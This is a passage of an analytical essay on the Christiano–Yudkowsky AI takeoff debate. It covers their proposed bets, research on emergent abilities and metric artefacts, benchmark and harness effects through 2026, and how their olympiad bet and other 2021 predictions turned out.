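In the comments on the transcript, Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. He wanted to guard against his own hindsight. He often saw events that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky, such as a research paper with a surprisingly large effect, and more often saw events that looked like evidence against him. But he couldn't be sure what Yudkowsky would have predicted in each case. He listed areas in which he expected to do better:

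- scores on AI benchmarks, and performance on practical tasks such as translation and driving, one, two and five years ahead;
- the economic effects of AI over two, five and ten years;
- the progress and adoption of other technologies, from solar power to biotechnology;
- investment in AI research and the market value of AI companies;
- the size of the improvements that new research papers report;
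- the relative success of different technical approaches, and the size and cost of leading models.

He suggested that both publish their predictions and reasons, let informed readers point out facts they had missed, and then revise, so that the result would depend less on who happened to know some detail. He also had ideas for measuring jumpiness, which they had failed to do when discussing Codex. One idea, credited to Karnofsky, was to take ten quantities and ask how many would have a year with four times as much change as any previous year. Another was to ask how much of AI's economic value would come from applications whose value had more than doubled in the past year. Someone who expects smooth growth should give low figures for both.

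Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to write up "Paul's View of the Next Five Years". If Yudkowsky disagreed with part of it, they would have something to bet on, and if not, Christiano could still earn credit by being right. Yudkowsky was trying to write his own version, in which the world starts to end in 2025, which his model did not rule out, but he said he had little stamina for long pieces. He thought even two rough pictures of the future would be much better than none, because a reader could return after five years and judge who had sounded right.

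Each thought the other was leaving him with an unfair share of the work. Christiano said he had named plenty of topics, and would have picked one at once if Yudkowsky had made him the same offer. He based his near-term forecasts on his beliefs about powerful AI, so he saw himself as putting both at risk. To him, Yudkowsky seemed to be criticising gradualists for their record while risking nothing before the end. Yudkowsky claimed to know very little about the years before the end, and thought that whoever considered the world more orderly should say where the order lies. In November he also complained that Christiano spent too little time on concrete possibilities and how they would fit his view.

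Christiano had good reason to want probabilities from both sides, because his own record couldn't show whether he should listen more to Yudkowsky. If he gave each of 20 surprising events a 5% chance, he would expect one to happen, but two or more would happen about a quarter of the time even if his probabilities were right. If exactly two happened, the result would favour Christiano by 1.4 to 1 if Yudkowsky had given each event 20%, but would favour Yudkowsky by 1.5 to 1 if he had given each 10%.

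Two forecasts published separately would be hard to compare if each author chose his own subjects. If both gave probabilities for the same list of questions, a reader could work out the likelihood ratio without either author having to bet money. A forecast from one side alone can still be compared with something if a third party has already supplied an opposing number. When Christiano predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI, Yudkowsky said readers should be impressed if that proved right, even though he had made no prediction himself. Share prices already reflected what investors expected, so Christiano was disagreeing with the market.

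They did eventually find a question on which their probabilities differed clearly, about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Whether only shared metrics can settle the dispute

Shah doubted that the central disagreement could produce a bet. On his reading, Yudkowsky expects the underlying source of AI's impact to stay at zero and then switch on. The two sides agree about basically everything until that happens, so they have nothing to bet on that would resolve earlier.

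A reader replied that this was true of only part of Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky also thinks that technology in general is full of odd discoveries with large effects, so he expects somewhat more breaks in ordinary trends. He had agreed that a sharp bend in the performance curves for programming or difficult mathematics, if caused by a single discovery, was much more likely on his view than on Christiano's. The two sides could bet on this, but the bet would mainly test his belief about technology in general, which could be right or wrong whether or not general intelligence has a threshold.

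Christiano could accept a disagreement with no observable consequences before the end, as long as Yudkowsky claimed no credit for past events or for those of the next five years. If both sides gave an outcome the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the outcome favours neither. Yudkowsky replied that he was claiming credit mainly against Hanson, because he thought AlphaGo had contradicted Hanson's earlier writing. He acknowledged that Christiano understood AI much better than many of the people who had agreed with Hanson. This answers part of the objection, but Yudkowsky had also said that Christiano's essay would convince the same sort of people who had agreed with Hanson.

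Soares distinguished between finding a bet and finding the underlying disagreement. The easiest bets to find may have little to do with takeoff. Christiano expected to win some because he knew more about current machine learning, and those wins would be almost no evidence about thresholds. If the two men looked only for questions on which their forecasts differed, they could make many bets and still not know why one of them expected the world to change within days.

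Bensinger preferred technical argument about how general intelligence works and whether current methods lead to it. He estimated that a hundred forecasts about AI benchmarks would supply perhaps 1–10% of the evidence for judging how well someone reasons about human-level AI. He still thought forecasters should state numbers, because "unlikely" can mean anything from 30% to 0.1%. Kokotajlo also wanted more attention to causes. He complained that people in the debate, including himself, had mostly exchanged historical comparisons.

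One reader proposed looking for the causes behind the comparisons, since cases that seem to belong together usually share some constraint, and each case is evidence of how tight that constraint is. Christiano expects competition to use up easy improvements quickly, as it does in financial markets. Yudkowsky had argued in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* that competition often leaves them unused. If this is what they disagree about, they can examine how strong competition is in AI research instead of arguing over whether AI is more like aeroplanes or bombs.

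The same reader gave an example of causal reasoning predicting better than a trend line. In the 1960s, economists fitted the Phillips curve to data showing that inflation was higher when unemployment was lower. In 1967 and 1968, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps separately argued that the relationship would not last, because people would come to expect the inflation and change their behaviour. In the recession of 1973–75, inflation and unemployment were both high. Friedman and Phelps had seen this possibility by thinking about causes, as Yudkowsky recommends. But economists could tell that they were right because everyone already accepted the two metrics, and because the theory implied something about them that the fitted curve did not.

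People who share a theory can sometimes do without a metric. The Manhattan Project's physicists shared a theory of nuclear reactions, so they could rely on a calculation of whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, without a record of earlier forecasts. Christiano and Yudkowsky shared no such theory of intelligence, so either could reject the other's model at the first step. A technical argument might have helped them find a better metric, but it was unlikely to replace one.

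Bensinger said he would change his mind a good deal if someone predicted progress in machine learning accurately for several years, because that would show that the field was far more predictable than he and Yudkowsky believed. He did not expect either of them to manage it.

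## Sudden on one measure and gradual on another, 2022–2026

Gwern Branwen argued in 2021 that people cannot tell which abilities a larger model will have from a smooth trend in next-word prediction scores. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues listed dozens of cases that fitted his argument. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

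### Abilities that appear with scale

Wei and colleagues mostly gathered published results. For each task, they took models of the same family, which share a design but differ in size, and plotted their scores against training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). On a typical graph, scores stay at the level of guessing for the smaller models and then climb steeply.

GPT-3 scored near zero on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until it had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

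Another benchmark, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that they had chosen the wrong kind of model. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters. Forecasts based on GPT-3's flat scores or on its developers' explanation for them would have been wrong.

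The size at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while much larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, perhaps because PaLM was trained on better data. The graphs also show how ability changes with model size, while the takeoff dispute is about how it changes over time. If developers quadrupled training compute every year, a jump between two models that differ tenfold in compute would take about 20 months.

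### Thirty steps, all of them correct

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simple explanation for many of these jumps. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. Suppose it gets each token right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all L tokens are right. If errors are independent, the chance of success is

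success = pᴸ.

The same formula applies to any task with L steps where one mistake spoils the result. With 30 steps it gives these figures.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 97% | 0.9 | 40% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% |

Success on the whole task rises from 4% to 74% as accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%. Below 90%, improvement is nearly invisible. A model that goes from 80% to 90% accuracy per step has halved its errors, but a test of 100 tasks will usually record no successes at 80% and about four at 90%.

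Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. They first had GPT-3 models of several sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored whole answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased. The same outputs showed steady improvement when they instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct each answer. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models sometimes got whole answers right.

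Next they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which Wei and colleagues had taken many examples. Over 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exactly matching answer, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. This concentration is meaningful because BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, so the jumps could have appeared under others.

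Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported any. The models' accuracy on single images rose smoothly with size. Requiring several correct classifications in a row alone made the ability look sudden.

Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as an explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring could explain only part of the pattern, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no chain of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. With two options, a model that moves from 49% to 51% confidence in the right one goes from no credit to full credit. The Brier score, which squares the distance between 1 and the probability the model gives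 the right answer, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. When they applied the Brier score to LaMDA, the jumps they had found on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

The case is strong for the models Schaeffer and his colleagues could test, but they couldn't test PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, which were private and had supplied some of the most striking examples, including Word in Context. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper itself claims only that some reported jumps are mirages, and says that large language models may still have emergent abilities.

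### When only the whole task counts

Users often have good reason to prefer the all-or-nothing metric, because someone who needs a 30-step calculation can't use one with three mistakes in it. The rise from 4% to 74% is the change that matters to that user, and counting correct steps hides it. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, but they know of no study that measures whether people's own judgements have all-or-nothing thresholds.

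By the same arithmetic, a precursor can have 95% of the technology and less than 10% of the impact, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2021. Suppose the error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year. Success on a 30-step task then rises from 4% to 21%, 47% and 69% over three years. But a forecaster who plots the error rate can predict this rise at the start.

To apply the formula, the forecaster has to know that the task consists of about 30 steps and that one error ruins it. A model that learns to notice and correct its own mistakes no longer follows the formula, and its success could rise much faster than the error rate suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that errors are not really independent. The calculation accounts well for jumps in arithmetic, where the steps are clear, but it is less useful for forecasting success at running a research project, where nobody knows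 the number of steps.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du and colleagues found in 2024 that some jumps remain under continuous metrics. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. According to the passages quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), models did no better than guessing on certain tasks until the loss fell below a specific value, even under continuous metrics. If loss falls predictably as models grow, knowing this threshold helps researchers forecast when the next family of models will reach it. But they can find the threshold only after some model has passed it, so the method doesn't help with an ability that no model has yet.

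Other researchers look for sudden changes during a single model's training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, of the text that small models produced. Several changed abruptly at the same time, which a scoring threshold would not explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and in models' internal representations.

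These results weaken the claim that every jump is an artefact. They are less informative about takeoff, because finished models may still improve smoothly from one to the next even if each changes sharply during training. Eric Michaud and colleagues hypothesise that language models learn many separate small skills and that larger models learn more of them. A model could learn each skill suddenly while its average over thousands of skills rises smoothly. A task that needs several skills would become possible when the model learns the last of them, as Yudkowsky had argued about a machine that doesn't work until every part is in place.

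Researchers have made less progress on predicting jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends testing a reported jump with continuous scores, different prompts and separate results for easy and hard questions. It also recommends looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Such a measure would give advance warning, as the inverse neutron count did for Chicago Pile-1. But *Emergence* (2025), a survey across several sciences, notes that prediction is extremely hard even for physical materials, which scientists understand much better than language models. According to the November 2026 review, it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

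### An index without a ceiling

Progress over time can also look different on different metrics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, introduced its Capabilities Index in October 2025. The index combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, out of more than three dozen. Models of similar strength have some benchmarks in common, so Epoch can place weak and strong models on one scale even if they share none. The scale assigns 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025.

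The record score on this index has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted a line to the data it had collected by 1 September 2026. Extended to 3 September, the line gives 165.3 (90% prediction interval 162.0 to 170.8). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch's page on the model later listed its score as 167, which the line reaches about six weeks after the release. From GPT-5 to Astra, the score rose by about 16 points a year. For 3 December 2026, the line gives 168.8 (165.2 to 175.0).

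A single benchmark cannot follow a straight line for long, because its score has to stay between 0% and 100%. Epoch relates scores to ability with a logistic curve, and gives the formula for a companion index of mathematics tests. If θ is a model's ability, b the difficulty of a question and a how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones, the chance of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

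When θ is far below b, p is close to zero and a gain in ability hardly changes it. The same gain raises p a lot when θ is near b, but very little once the model gets nearly everything right. Steady progress in ability therefore produces an S-shaped curve on any one test.

Progress can look very steep on a single benchmark such as FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and Astra reached 97.6% fourteen months later. Over the same period, the record on the index rose from about 147 to 167. A logistic curve relating the benchmark score to the index, with b = 156 and a = 0.34, comes close to both scores.

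| Capabilities Index | Score on the curve | Gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 147 | 4% | – |
| 151 | 15% | 11 points |
| 155 | 42% | 26 points |
| 159 | 73% | 32 points |
| 163 | 92% | 18 points |
| 167 | 98% | 6 points |

Each row represents the same gain in ability, which takes about three and a half months at the trend rate. More than half of the rise in the score happens in the seven months when ability goes from 151 to 159. Some logistic curve will fit any two end points, so these two cannot confirm the curve, but they show that the score can rise from 5% to 97.6% without ability accelerating.

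The two scores also come from different versions of the test. The first set had 50 problems, so 5% means two or three correct answers. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set of 43, as part of a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct solution can be marked wrong if the answer key has an error, so some of the rise may come from the corrections, but no plausible correction would account for most of it.

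### A step change in puzzle games

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain in this way. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, which the ARC Prize foundation set by testing about 500 members of the public. People can solve every game. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7%.

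If an S-curve in general ability were the whole explanation, models that score similarly on Epoch's index should also score similarly on ARC-AGI-3. The available results do not fit this prediction well.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Capabilities Index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 158.7 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 7.8% |
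| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 167 | 62.7% |

From Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5, the index rises by almost four points, but the game score does not change. Sol and Opus 5 have nearly the same index score, but Opus 5 scores almost four times as high on the games. Epoch's estimates for individual models have margins of error of a few points, so the order of the middle models is uncertain. Even so, the games seem to measure something that the index mostly averages out.

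ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish a game, and it calls the result a "more binary-like pattern". In its most favourable set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation describes Astra as a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

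This supports Yudkowsky's point that an average can stay on trend while a particular ability arrives quickly. It is weaker evidence about neglected discoveries or decisive thresholds. The benchmark was less than six months old, so Christiano could say, as he did about EfficientZero, that developers had only just started to work on it. Several companies' models had also begun to improve before Astra, so anyone watching the scores had about two months' notice. That would be very little notice for a dangerous ability.

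### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

Part of the change in ARC-AGI-3 scores depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and lets a model save notes to use later. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness. ARC Prize also tested it with a Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

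OpenAI had already shown in July 2026 that these features could raise an earlier model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record of play grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Fixing both problems raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra later confirmed that the features have a large effect.

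The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning, 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The article also corrects a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which many outlets, including The Next Web, had published. Those figures come from different harnesses, and the comparable rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

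Someone who knew only the scores could mistake the effect of the harness for a sudden advance in AI. In this case, products such as ChatGPT already had the missing feature, so their users had access to abilities that the official test did not show. Yet a change of harness can also be a real advance. If nobody had thought of letting a model keep its reasoning until one company did it, that simple addition would have suddenly made the company's existing model far more capable. Anyone forecasting a benchmark therefore has to specify which harness counts, as well as which metric.

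### The change of slope in 2024

Epoch's index has risen steadily since 2024, and faster than before. Epoch AI compared a single straight line with two lines that meet at a bend, using data from December 2021 to December 2025, and the two lines fitted better. Their slopes were 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards, nearly double. The uncertainty is large, since the 90% intervals include speed-ups from 1.3 to 3.1 times and a bend as early as March 2023.

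Epoch connects the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, five months after the estimated date of the change. The gap may come from Epoch's method, which required the two lines to meet, so a sudden rise in level would look like a change of slope that began earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for such a rise. It compared eight kinds of curve on four metrics, fitting each to earlier results and checking how well it predicted later ones. On three metrics, the best description used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with a jump between them and progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models. The fourth metric, an index of unusual programming tasks, showed no acceleration. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual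 metrics, so the data do not settle whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually.

The trend lines Epoch published in September 2026 give an estimate of the jump's size. In mid-September 2024 the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, which was rising by about 6.4 points a year. That puts reasoning models about nine months ahead of the older trend when they appeared, compared with Christiano's estimate of about ten years for AlphaGo.

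Nine months is small enough to be consistent with the gradual view, but the change of slope is harder to reconcile with it. The acceleration appeared in programming and mathematics, and Yudkowsky had said that a sharp bend in those fields would favour his view if it came from a single discovery. It is doubtful that one discovery caused the acceleration, because Epoch notes that developers made several related changes within a few months. They used more computation to answer each question, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and had models write out their reasoning.

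Christiano predicted acceleration, but he expected it to come from AI doing more of the research. Epoch attributes this acceleration to changes in training and use, so it does not confirm his mechanism either. In 2021 neither man said how sharp a change in slope would have to be to count, or how likely he thought one was. If the sudden view had given this outcome a 40% probability and the gradual view 20%, the outcome would favour the sudden view by 2 to 1, about as much as one surprising benchmark result.

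## How the recorded predictions came out, 2022–2026

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They gave probabilities for this event, though they never said how likely a change of slope was. The IMO is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each, spread over two sessions of four and a half hours each.

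### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the comments on their September chat, which they had just published. Yudkowsky thought that theorem-proving programs had a lot of unused potential. He wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines about them in 2023 and an AI gold medal in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%, then 2%, and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus gave about 8%, and Yudkowsky said his own figure was at least double that, or 16%.

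Christiano then worked through the previous ten olympiads, imagining how a very impressive automatic prover would do. He judged gold unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and imaginable in two. He had underestimated how often four solved problems are enough for gold. An AI could also try every year, so it needed only one easy set of problems. He raised his forecast to 8%.

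Early in 2022, Christiano published the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave under 8%, and Yudkowsky over 16%, to an "AI made before the IMO" being able to win gold within the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. They took the conditions from an existing challenge but dropped its requirement that developers release their system publicly beforehand, because neither cared about it. Silver and bronze would not count, though Christiano thought an AI might have a 20% chance of one of those.

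He separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the four years. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases he counted problem 3. The exceptions steer the choice away from subjects in which a machine can often reach an answer by brute force. Yudkowsky gave no probability for an AI solving the hardest problem.

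In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points, one short of gold, and took up to three days on some of the solutions. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved five of the six 2025 problems within the contest's time limits. Both models scored 35 points, the threshold for gold. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's.

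The deadline had caused some confusion because both men had at first spoken of the end of 2025. On the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle it on the more precise version, whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. The July results satisfied both versions. Christiano confirmed the outcome, and the market resolved to "yes".

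His forecast about the hardest problem came out differently. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants fully solved. But Christiano's rule selected problem 3, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and the programs failed to solve problem 3. In 2025 the rule selected problem 6, a combinatorics problem that neither language model solved. One reader of the bet, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, had warned that gold was much more likely than a solution to the hardest problem. He pointed out that in 2015 a program could have scored 35 points without any hope of solving the final combinatorics problem. The models that won gold in 2025 scored 35 points without solving problem 6, although they were general language models and he had been imagining specialised solvers.

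### What the result is worth

An AI won gold, which Yudkowsky had given a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by about 1.1 to 1 (92% to 84%). Starting from even odds, Yudkowsky would need five results like the first to pass 20 to 1 in his favour, while Christiano would need 33 like the second.

The wins would also have to be independent. Suppose the two men had made similar bets on coding tools and research mathematics. If language models in general improved faster than Christiano expected, Yudkowsky would win all the bets for the same reason, and together they would provide little more evidence than a single win.

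Christiano at first suggested that anyone who had given both men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. A reader thought 1.05 times as much would be more reasonable, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano basically agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. He and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for a few hours, so the bet compared two quick guesses and only indirectly the views behind them.

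Some onlookers made better forecasts than either of them. Soon after the prediction market opened, one reader reported betting its price down from 58% to 40%, and another estimated 30%. A 40% forecast gave the actual outcome 2.5 times the probability that Yudkowsky's did and 5 times the probability that Christiano's did. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Christiano thought academics might side with him, but said he was uneasy about this because he would have preferred Yudkowsky's opinion to be the unusual one. Evidently, people could expect a gold medal without relying on Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence.

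### Speed or suddenness

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard" (sudden) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The second change implies that he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff was going to be sudden as if it was not. Given his overall forecast of 8% for gold, that works out to about 13% if takeoff was going to be sudden and 6% otherwise.

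He reasoned that a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social circumstances limit progress more than the slow, smooth scaling-up of models does. He said he would change his view less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He also explained why the bet had little bearing on several matters. There was almost no trend to extrapolate. Investment in theorem-proving had been low, so a surprise would not contradict his belief in steady progress in crowded fields. Theorem-proving also had too little economic importance to test his forecast of heavy investment before takeoff.

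By 2025 the point about low investment no longer held, because the two winning systems were general language models from some of the best-funded laboratories in the world. The surprise came from a crowded field, so it counts somewhat more against Christiano than a win by a small theorem-proving group would have. But he had also predicted that important abilities would come from the mainstream, while Yudkowsky expected them to come from outside it.

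The bet was only on whether an AI would reach gold by a certain date, so it tested the speed of progress. The intermediate results are better evidence about whether progress was sudden. In the September chat, Christiano said that AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks, and that Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that AI would go quickly from much worse than people to much better. In November he gave a 20% chance that an AI winning gold would solve all six problems, and guessed that Yudkowsky would give a higher number.

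By early 2022, an OpenAI program had solved two olympiad problems. By April 2024, specialised programs could solve 27 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the 25.9 of an average gold medallist. That July, AI scored just short of gold, and a year later it reached gold by solving five problems out of six. The prediction market stood at 69% after the near miss, so people following the subject had a year's notice. This looks more like Christiano's picture of gradual progress than like a jump. Progress was still quick, and AI soon passed the level of a gold medallist. Fourteen months after the gold medals, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's research-level problems.

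Christiano was more clearly wrong in another forecast from the same comments. He thought the olympiad challenge was "significantly more than 5 years away". His median guess was that in five years automatic solvers would solve 10% of the problems shortlisted for the olympiad, excluding geometry and one type of inequality. Less than four years after the forecast, each winning model solved four of the five problems outside geometry in the 2025 contest. Five problems is a small sample, but his estimate of 10% was far too low.

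Yudkowsky had asked Christiano how far ahead he could reliably say "not yet", and suggested a limit of about two years. Yudkowsky had once asked a gathering of leading AI researchers for the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one of them named anything, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and AI reached the stated level the year after the deadline. Christiano answered that his horizon depended on how long and robust a trend he was extrapolating. The gold medal is some evidence for Yudkowsky's two-year limit in a field without much of a trend.

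Commenting on the published bet, Yudkowsky pointed out that he had first offered to bet on three events he considered more likely in Christiano's world than in his own. They were ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the end, and developers spending $10 trillion to train one model. None has happened. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, and he expected training runs of that size only after people had already faced the risk from misaligned AI. The four-year doubling is Christiano's own criterion, so its absence will count against him only if the economy moves to faster growth without it.

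### Eight statements from autumn 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky's transcript with Cotra shows that both men liked to extend the same trend lines and agreed on hardly any other bets. But they made other predictions about the following years that readers can now compare with events. Most have no probability or date, so they give no likelihood ratio, and the verdicts below are judgements.

| Who | Statement | Verdict in October 2026 | View it favours |
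|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI investment will reach "something more like trillions" | On course | Gradual |
| Yudkowsky | That sounds "pretty darn prohibited" | Open, but in trouble | Gradual |
| Christiano | Codex income starts at "<$10M/year and then doubling every year thereafter" | Wrong, far too low | Sudden, slightly |
| Christiano | "nvidia can't maintain that markup" | Wrong so far | Sudden, slightly |
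| Christiano | Machine translation grows "more like 2x/year than 10x/year" | Probably right, but too easy | Neither |
| Yudkowsky | "bureaucratic obstacles to prevent much GDP" | Right about growth, doubtful about the cause | Neither |
| Yudkowsky | AI companions become "a hundred-billion-dollar industry" | Open until 2031 | Neither |
| Christiano | Progress becomes "more and more predictable" | Too vague to score | Neither |

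### Spending and revenue

Christiano's forecast of trillions of dollars in spending covered research on both AI and the hardware it runs on. His example of things getting crazy was Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research.

Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, reported that the four companies' capital spending, on things like data centres and chips, was $410 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent, later raised its 2026 capital spending plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026).

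These figures cover more than Christiano was estimating. Automating AI research accounts for only part of the total, because companies use the same data centres to serve customers and run ordinary cloud services. Even so, $725 billion a year is hard to reconcile with investment staying modest. If the four companies carry out their plans, they will have spent more than $1.1 trillion in two years, and another year of 77% growth would take annual spending to about $1.3 trillion.

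Revenue is much smaller. Christiano thought AI companies' revenue could "pretty seamlessly" reach a few hundred billion dollars a year, and would probably be in the trillions by the time investment was. Reuters (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Axios (2026) reported nearly $70 billion for OpenAI (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*), about seven weeks after The Business Times (2026) had reported a little over $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). The Reuters and Axios figures come from unnamed sources, and all three convert recent income into a yearly rate. Together the two companies were earning something like $105 billion to $135 billion a year.

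The gap between spending and revenue fits Christiano's remark that people would invest "largely in hopes of future profit". It fits less well with Yudkowsky's argument that regulation would keep profits too low to justify such investment, since investors did not wait for huge profits and regulators did not keep chatbots or coding assistants off the market.

His actual words are harder to fault. He said trillions were prohibited, but elsewhere in the chat he mentioned competing companies investing "mere hundreds of billions" without calling that impossible. So the present figures fall just short of what he ruled out. If annual spending passes a trillion dollars and revenue follows, he will have been wrong about the years before takeoff, though he could still be right about takeoff itself.

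### Coding tools and Nvidia

Christiano expected Codex, OpenAI's programming model, to ramp up quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double annually. GitHub began charging for Copilot, an assistant built on Codex, in June 2022. If revenue had been the full $10 million a year then, annual doubling would bring it to $160 million by June 2026. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year at the current rate, more than double the rate at the start of the year. One company's product was already bringing in about sixteen times what Christiano's forecast implied for the technology by that June.

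Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if it leapt ahead within two. A forecast this broad can still gain credit. Suppose, for illustration, that both men centred their forecasts on $160 million, with a typical error of a factor of 3 for Christiano and a factor of 30 for Yudkowsky. If each forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an outcome of $2.5 billion favours Yudkowsky by 5.3 to 1. An outcome of exactly $160 million would have favoured Christiano by 3.1 to 1, because he had put more probability there.

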